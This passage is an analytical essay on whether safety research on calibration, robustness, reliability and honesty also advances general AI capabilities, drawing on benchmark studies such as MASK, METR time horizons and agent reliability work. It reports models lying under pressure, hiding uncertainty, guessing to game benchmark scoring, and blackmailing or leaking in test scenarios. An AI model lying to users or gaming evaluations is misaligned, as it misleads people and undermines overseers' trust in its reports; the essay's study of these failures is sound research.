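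Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they worry that people stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually switched to measures that didn't. This is a good reason to design benchmarks on which bigger models don't score higher by default, and to distrust loose claims of safety progress. But it doesn't show that the research behind a benchmark correlated with general ability speeds up AI.

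### Size, release dates and other explanations

The capabilities score may also measure something narrower than general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers reduce benchmark results to a few underlying abilities, the dominant one is often a proxy for model size, a criticism he makes of principal component analysis in particular. The results in *Safetywashing* are consistent with this, since TruthfulQA's correlation with training compute was 83.1%, slightly higher than its correlation with the capabilities score.

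This matters less for the question Ren and colleagues most wanted to answer: where should safety researchers put their effort? A correlation with model size is useful evidence about whether larger models will fix a problem anyway, in which case researchers may do more good elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about whether fixing the problem sooner would make models more capable.

Newer models still show a dominant general factor. The first principal component in Zhu's data accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation across twelve benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75 per cent across ten benchmarks and 156 models. But Zhu also found that release date predicted about half the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the date trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the benchmarks'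 shared variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Release dates can affect the correlation because newer models differ from older ones in more than general ability. If every major developer adopted a good jailbreak defence in the same year, models released afterwards would be both more capable and harder to jailbreak. The two scores would rise together even if the defence had no effect on capability. A high correlation can therefore result from successful safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that this can happen, and say that researchers could then move on to other problems.

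A single capability score also misses some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one score predicts most benchmark results well, but cites an analysis with a second component that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. A safety method could improve coding, which is useful for AI research, while barely changing a model's score on the main component.

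### Testing more models and more benchmarks

The 40% cut-off is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it strictly. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40% across that many models is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to nearly 70%. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that two safety benchmarks for AI agents appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −64%. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. The results also depended on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, where models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, one accuracy measure had a correlation of 71% with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognized had a correlation of only 16%.

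AgentHarm, another of their benchmarks, shows why a negative correlation can mislead. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score but the second-lowest score of the 18 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It may have refused more often or simply been bad at the tasks.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a larger replication of *Safetywashing*, and it supports that paper's main finding but complicates the explanation. The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship to capability was strongly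 negative. The exceptions were tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of avoiding needless refusals. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as one would expect if developers mostly choose how cautious to make a model.

Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, format was about twice as strong a predictor as subject of which benchmarks would rank models similarly. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks in which an AI judge scored free-form replies.

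This raises a doubt about the 2024 results that Ren and colleagues didn't address. Many of their capability benchmarks were multiple-choice, as was their version of TruthfulQA, while the jailbreak tests used free-form replies. This difference in format could explain some of the gap between the correlations of 81.2% and −31.4%. Format can't explain everything, because models in MACHIAVELLI also choose from listed actions, and its correlation was negative.

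The figures for particular safety properties may also have changed since 2024. Wang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU and GPQA. Its correlation with jailbreak resistance was 8% across 21 models and 34% after they added 20 more. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios went from −44% to −16% as they added models. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. So it would be unwise to rely on the 2024 figures for a current model, even where the general pattern holds.

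Better measurements would help show whether improved safety directly leads to a capability advance. They would tell us little about the money route, because a fix can be worth paying for without raising general ability, as with the medical chatbot that learned to say "I don't know". A strongly negative correlation between safety scores and general ability could even make a fix more valuable. If sycophancy gets worse as models improve, a customer who dislikes it can't solve the problem by waiting for the next model, and may pay more to a company that has fixed it.

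## Robustness and reliability as abilities

In the 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks, accuracy on distorted questions rose with general ability, while resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly. Both count as robustness, a word that covers at least four different properties. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims:

- Resistance to adversarial inputs: a claimant sends a document designed to make the agent misread it, and the agent reads it correctly anyway.
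- Resistance to misuse prompts: a user tries to talk the agent into helping with a fraudulent claim, and it refuses.
- Stability under ordinary changes: a garage innocently changes the layout of its bills, and the agent copes.
- Consistency over repeated runs: the agent gets the same claim twice and makes the same decision both times.

Researchers can improve some of these without improving the others, so whether the model can then do more needs a separate answer for each.

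### Hostile inputs and the cost in accuracy

If an insurer's AI agent gains a defence against doctored documents, it does better only on claims where someone has tampered with the evidence. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, this would not count as a new ability, because the agent could already read untampered documents correctly. The insurer may still refuse to let the agent open letters from strangers until it has the defence.

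In image recognition, defences of this kind used to make models worse at ordinary tasks. The standard method is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool a network and then train it to label the altered images correctly. In a 2022 survey of research areas, Hendrycks wrote that adversarial training dramatically reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and that almost no method for adversarial robustness in vision improved that accuracy. A common explanation is that networks rely partly on faint patterns that match the right label but disappear when the image changes slightly. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore those patterns, so it loses the information they provided.

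This history supports Hendrycks's side of the argument, but the loss of accuracy was also a practical problem, because developers are reluctant to adopt a defence that makes their product worse. Image researchers have since recovered much of the lost accuracy by training larger networks on far more images. How much accuracy a defence sacrifices therefore depends on the method and the training data, and a future method might sacrifice none.

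Text models fit this pattern less closely. Hendrycks noted that automated attacks on text models did little to improve general capabilities, but that tricky examples written by people did seem to improve them. This makes sense if people who try to fool a model usually find something it doesn't understand. Training on their examples would then teach the model something that also helps it answer ordinary questions. Whether adversarial robustness research advances general capabilities therefore depends partly on the kind of adversary researchers consider.

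Of the four, resistance to misuse is most clearly not a capability advance. A model that refuses to help with fraud knows no more about insurance than before, and defences against misuse often make models refuse harmless requests too, as Desai and colleagues found. A more precise defence would let the agent answer a fraud investigator's legitimate questions about staged accidents, which a cruder one would block, but this only restores something the undefended model could already do. The larger effect is on release decisions. A developer may hold back a strong model until it trusts the safeguards, so research on safeguards can bring an existing capability to the public sooner.

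### Small errors on long tasks

The case for counting reliability as a capability is much stronger on long tasks, where small errors compound. If one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would hardly show this improvement, because accuracy per step rises by only 0.9 percentage points. The longest task the agent can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693.

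Most real mistakes can be repaired, which changes the calculation. An agent that makes mistakes on 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent, so it also completes the task about 90 per cent of the time. Noticing one's own mistakes is useful in almost any task, so it is hard to justify excluding it from a list of general capabilities that includes reasoning and planning.

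METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them.

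METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributed this growth primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If METR is right about the cause, greater reliability has helped AI systems improve at the kind of work they would need to do to speed up AI research.

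Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of METR's results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The chance of success halves each time task length increases by T₅₀, the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon should then be about 0.32 times T₅₀, and the 99 per cent horizon about one-seventieth of it. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of success. If this model of failure were exactly right, improving an agent's reliability would be the same thing as lengthening the tasks it can do.

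Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits the data only roughly. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it put the 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less dependable on short tasks than the formula implies.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Under Ord's formula, GPT-5's success rate should have fallen from 99 to 86 per cent over that range. Fithian concludes that raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold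 increases. The time a task takes people is therefore an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

Horizons have since become much longer and harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The interval is so wide partly because few of the tasks are long enough. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set and had timed people on only five of them. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again warned that these capabilities are getting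 harder to measure.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work appears to be much harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Part of the gap may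 exist because agents perform less reliably under ordinary changes, although real work also requires background knowledge and cooperation with other people.

### Two agents that average 50 per cent

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length might always solve the same half of them and always fail the rest, or it might solve each task on half its attempts. METR found that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

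Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score they call outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a particular task, then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The table compares the steady agent, the coin-flip agent and an agent like GPT-5, which is assumed to solve each of the mixed tasks half the time.

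| | Steady agent | Coin-flip agent | Agent like GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency over very many runs | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Expected outcome consistency over five runs | 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 50% | 96.9% | 65.6% |
| Tasks solved in all five tries | 50% | 3.1% | 34.4% |

The coin-flip agent's score over five runs is above zero because five tosses can't split evenly, and sometimes they all come up the same way.

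Suppose one agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest. Which is more capable depends on whether anyone can easily check the answers. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the first agent five times on each task, keep whatever passes, and solve about 97 per cent of the tasks. Rerunning the second agent never gets her past 50 per cent. An insurer that has to pay or refuse each claim immediately can't test answers this way first, so it would prefer the second agent if it could find out which half of the claims that agent handles correctly.

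The definitions of capability differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for feasibility at one success in eight attempts, so every task is feasible for the coin-flip agent and only half are feasible for the steady one. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, so they would probably say the steady agent is capable of half the tasks and the coin-flip agent of none.

Training that turned the coin-flip agent into the steady one would raise its consistency from 0 to 1 without changing its average score, but the agent would then fail half the tasks every time. Training that made the coin-flip agent always succeed would raise consistency by the same amount and double its average score. Both kinds of training would greatly improve consistency, but only the second is an obvious capability advance. A researcher who wants to avoid capabilities externalities can therefore try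 to make failures repeatable and predictable rather than rarer.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is separate from capability, which makes their study the best evidence for answering "no". They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures for them:

- Consistency has four measures, which cover the outcome, the kinds of action the agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.
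- Robustness has three, which compare accuracy under ordinary conditions with accuracy after tool failures, changes of data format and rewordings of the instructions.
- Predictability has three, which compare the agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Safety has two, which cover how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and the study used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier check. Each agent attempted each task five times. The study did not include deliberate attacks.

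The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes scores averaged over both benchmarks. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

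The components of the score make the separation look even wider. The table compares the least and most accurate agents.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and nearly four-fifths of the difference comes from predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculate predictability from the Brier score, which improves when a model simply becomes more accurate. An agent that always claimed to be 100 per cent confident would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. So part of the small improvement in reliability is probably just an improvement in accuracy.

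But a small gain on this scale can mean a large change for users, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, above GPT-5.5's 0.71. Its average accuracy was 16.7 per cent, so it can't have solved more than that share of the tasks on all five tries. The most accurate agent's average, combined with its outcome consistency of 0.85, implies that it solved at least 60 per cent of them every time. A customer could depend on the newer, more accurate agent for far more work, although the two consistency scores are close.

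This also resolves an apparent conflict with METR, which attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability. METR is referring to how often agents make mistakes and whether they recover. Rabanser and colleagues would count that kind of progress mostly as accuracy, because they designed their measures to separate how agents fail from how often they fail. The arithmetic of the 100-step task also concerns how often errors occur, so it supports counting work that makes errors rarer as a capability advance, but not work that only makes them easier to predict.

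Most agents coped well with some ordinary changes, such as tool failures and new data formats, but several did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. An agent that misreads a GAIA request may run an entirely different web search. Making agents less sensitive to wording would let users get results that they could previously get only by finding the right phrase. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the agent already had the ability, since one phrasing worked, but a user who never found that phrasing would reasonably say that the agent couldn't do the task.

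Larger models were generally better at coping with changes and at stating their confidence, but they were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. Developers can't rely on scale alone to make models consistent, which is a reason for safety researchers to work on consistency.

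None of this shows that work on reliability leaves capability unchanged. The study found that more accurate agents are not much more reliable, but the dispute is about whether making an agent more reliable also makes it more capable. To settle that, researchers would have to train a model for consistency and then test its general abilities. Rabanser and colleagues expect some effect. They describe the evaluation of reliability as "a basis for accelerating model development", because developers have to know where agents fail before they can build more capable ones. A critic of capabilities externalities could cite that sentence as an admission that reliability work advances capabilities.

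They also consider the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, which would succeed every time, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In an accompanying essay, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy on unsupervised, high-stakes work would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before reliability stopped mattering. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. METR does not publish a time horizon even at 99 per cent reliability, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

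### Self-driving cars

People who think robustness must be a capability often point to self-driving cars. For years, prototypes could handle most journeys, but companies couldn't remove the driver because the cars failed in rare situations, such as unusual roadworks or bad weather. If poor robustness was what kept the prototypes from becoming a working taxi service, then improving robustness created the service. Christiano's argument about language models has a similar form.

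Rare failures can matter a great deal. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 10,000 ten-mile trips a day, and a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles on average. The cars complete about 99 per cent of their trips, but the fleet needs about 100 rescues a day. If engineers cut the failure rate to one in 100,000 miles, the completion rate rises by only about one percentage point, to 99.99 per cent. The fleet then needs about one rescue a day, which may make the business viable.

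The reply is that removing a barrier to use is different from adding general ability. The self-driving car could already steer, plan a route and recognize pedestrians on an ordinary day. Making it more robust would not help it write software or design an experiment, and it drives the typical mile no better than before. The driving example is good evidence that robustness has commercial value, so it supports the money route more than the direct route.

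This reply works best when the fix is specific to driving, such as a better sensor for fog. It works less well when the failure comes from a lack of understanding. Recognizing that a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light takes some understanding of people and rules, and a method that taught cars to handle novel situations in general might well work in other systems too. Hendrycks observed in 2022 that Tesla had tried to improve robustness with petabytes of driving data and had not solved the problem. He took this as evidence that more of the usual progress doesn't produce robustness. It could also mean that the cars lacked a more general kind of understanding, and research that supplied it would be capabilities research.

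Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so developers have partly overcome the barrier, but this success doesn't show how much of the improvement would transfer to other kinds of AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to self-driving and other fields, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The ability to work for a long time without failing in one field therefore does not imply the same ability in another.

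Unreliability is less of a barrier to using a language model when someone checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, but the researchers would not accept it as an autonomous system. Nobody is there to catch the errors of a driverless taxi or an AI agent that pays out claims on its own.

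## Accuracy, calibration and honesty told apart

A language model can give a false answer for several reasons. It may have the facts wrong, or it may be guessing without indicating that it is unsure. It may also have the facts right but state something false, perhaps because its instructions give it a reason to. When Christiano complained that AI systems confidently say false things, he didn't distinguish between these causes, but Hendrycks's reply depends on doing so.

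Hendrycks and Woodside divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and counted only accuracy as a capability goal. Hendrycks quoted their reasoning in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. They thought a model trained to seek the truth as far as possible would be a general research tool rather than just a fact-checker, and that people would probably use it for capabilities research. Calibration and honesty only affect how a model reports its beliefs, so a model can improve at both without learning anything new about the world.

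### Three models with the same score

Three hypothetical models each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions. A model's "belief" here is the answer it represents internally as true.

| | Beliefs that are right | Answers that are right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate only | 95 | 50 | 100% |
| Calibrated only | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Honest only | 50 | 50 | 100% |

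The accurate model has learned almost all the interactions, but a drug company's sales team wrote its instructions, and it gives false answers to 45 questions that it could have answered correctly. The honest model reports exactly what it believes and how confident it is, but half its beliefs are false because it learned them from outdated leaflets. The calibrated model, a contrived example, always states the opposite of what it believes. Half its beliefs are right, so half its answers are too, and it correctly gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being right.

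A test that only counts right answers would give all three models the same score. The honest model needs better facts to score higher, and Hendrycks would call supplying them capabilities work. Training the accurate model to stop misreporting its beliefs would raise its score from 50 to 95 without teaching it any new facts.

That rise poses a problem for Hendrycks, because he uses ordinary accuracy to judge whether research advances general capabilities. He could reply that ordinary tests put no pressure on a model to lie. If models already report what they believe on such tests, honesty training can do little to raise their scores. This is a better reply than saying that the model's knowledge hasn't changed, because a pharmacist could now do far more with the model.

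Hendrycks's example of honesty research without a capabilities externality was a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on latent knowledge, which is what a model represents internally, whether or not its output reflects it. Honesty research in Hendrycks's sense includes finding out what a model represents as true, for instance by examining its internal activity. Finding this out doesn't improve the model's knowledge, reasoning or planning. Safety researchers want to do it because it could expose a model like the sales team's.

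But if a model's internal beliefs are often more accurate than its answers, a method that reads them out will also give users better answers. Whether that is a capability advance depends on whether we count abilities that were latent in the model. The same question came up with Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiment.

### Lying under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent of making someone believe that statement. They leave open whether language models believe things as people do, and count a model as believing an answer if it gives that answer consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say something else.

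The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that the researchers can detect models that have merely adapted to the public ones. Each example concerns a fact that the researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They test a model in three steps:

1. They give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which honesty conflicts with some other aim. The model might have to write a press statement for an organization that would prefer a different fact.
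2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is stable.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do statements made when the model has no consistent belief on the matter. The honesty score is the percentage of examples on which the model didn't lie.

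Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were widely used in early 2025. Grok 2 lied on 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 per cent. Models often evaded the question, so none of the leading models they charted was openly honest on more than 46 per cent of the examples. Yet highly capable models tended to answer more than 70 per cent of the neutral questions correctly.

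For 27 of the models, the researchers compared scores with training compute. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 87.3% with compute, and honesty had one of −59.9%. Honesty therefore tended to fall as compute increased, whereas TruthfulQA scores rose with general ability in *Safetywashing*. This strongly supports Hendrycks's claim that honesty and accuracy differ, and that developers won't get honesty just by building larger models.

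The negative correlation may exaggerate how dishonest larger models are. Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, and their scoring counts a model as lying only when it has a consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 40 per cent of the examples and lies on half of those. It then lies on 20 per cent of all the examples and gets an honesty score of 80. A larger model that has consistent beliefs on 90 per cent and lies on two-fifths of those lies on 36 per cent of all the examples and gets a score of 64. The larger model scores lower even though it is less likely to lie when it has a consistent belief.

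Larger models may also lie more because they are better at following instructions. Many pressure prompts assign the model a role or ask for a particular kind of text, and a model that plays the role well will give the answers the role requires. Hendrycks lists following clear instructions as a general capability. If this explains part of the result, then that capability makes models less honest in these cases, and training a model to be more honest may make it less obedient.

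Still, the benchmark seems to detect something real. Its automatic scoring matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 sampled examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a prompt meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's scoring 83.6 per cent of the time.

### Ways to make models more honest

A correlation across models can't show what honesty training does to any one of them. Ren and colleagues tried two methods of making models more honest on two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The simpler method added an instruction to be honest and truthful at the start of the prompt. For the other, called LoRRA, they recorded the model's internal activity under prompts that called for honesty and prompts that called for dishonesty, took the difference, and trained small additions to the network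 that pushed its activity in the honest direction.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, added a similar difference to the model's activations while it was running, without training it. They added it most strongly in the middle layers and more weakly towards either end. Six of the seven open models scored better on MASK with this method than with no intervention or with steering at only one layer. Steering at one layer made two of the models less honest than they were with no intervention.

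OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

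| Method | Effect on honesty | Check on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | MASK score up 12.2% (Llama-2-7B) and 8.8% (Llama-2-13B) | Not part of the comparison |
| LoRRA | MASK score up 6.6% (Llama-2-7B) and 13.1% (Llama-2-13B) | Not part of the comparison |
| Steering many layers | MASK score from 20.8 to 38.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Not part of the comparison |
| Confessions | Unconfessed misbehaviour in 4.4% of cases on average | No scores in OpenAI's announcement |

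None of these results shows whether general ability stayed the same. An instruction in the prompt doesn't change the network, so it can't add knowledge, though it may change how the model performs. Steering could impair performance on other tasks, and Góral and colleagues focused on MASK, so their results don't rule this out. Confessions are rewarded separately, which removes any direct pressure on the main answer, but the same network produces both outputs, so training one could still affect the other.

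The 4.4 per cent is a share of all the test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have left about one fault in eleven unconfessed. OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. By Hendrycks's division, a model that hasn't noticed its mistake is inaccurate, not dishonest. To eliminate the remaining misses, a developer would have to make the model better at recognizing its own errors. That skill helps with almost any long task, so further progress on confessions may require work that Hendrycks would call capabilities research.

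A larger study did check general ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. One was deception, which meant stating something that the model privately knows to be false. Another was concealing uncertainty, a fault of calibration. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and built on whatever worked. They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

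share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The improvement itself matters more to the question of externalities than who found it.

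Chen and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). They rejected a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. The methods they reported passed, so it is possible to make a small model much less deceptive without a clear loss in these three abilities. They warn that the methods may have harmed abilities the study didn't measure.

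But this check detects only losses, so a method that reduced deception and also greatly improved the model's mathematics would have passed. People who worry about capabilities externalities are concerned about such gains. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether safety training damages models, so a one-sided check made sense for them. Someone applying Hendrycks's rule would need to check for improvements too.

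Other details make large gains in general ability seem unlikely. The agents couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher, and 74 per cent of their methods drew on the small model's own outputs. In a separate trial, an agent corrected all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agent used about 2,400 training examples, which is very little data for learning new general skills. The training looks more like a change in how the model uses the skills it already has.

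### Why models guess

Most hallucinations aren't lies by MASK's definition, because a model that invents, say, a birthday usually has no correct belief to contradict. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both main stages of training. Three of the paper's four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

Kalai and colleagues prove that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, producing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. Roughly, the model's error rate in producing statements is at least twice its error rate in judging them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after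 this stage.

The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text are about right overall. This kind of calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. A model may correctly treat every date as unlikely to be someone's birthday and still give one when a user asks. To avoid the falsehood, it also has to abstain. OpenAI's data, which the paper reproduces, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. Some calibration research may therefore restore calibration lost in later training, which supports Hendrycks's view that it adds no general ability.

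Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but developers also want high scores on popular tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) made the same case.

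Kalai and colleagues don't think that a few more hallucination tests will help while the main ones reward guessing. They want the main tests to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer would still earn one point and an abstention none. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

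p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

Consider a model that answers all of 100 questions and another that abstains on 40 of them:

| | Always answers | Sometimes abstains |
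|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Ordinary score | 60 | 55 |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 20 | 50 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −60 | 40 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −300 | 10 |

At t = 0.75, the model that always answers scores 60 − (40 × 3) = −60, and the one that abstains scores 55 − (5 × 3) = 40. An ordinary leaderboard would rank them the other way round. If the two models have the same knowledge, abstaining loses five right answers and prevents 35 wrong ones, which raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one-seventh of a point.

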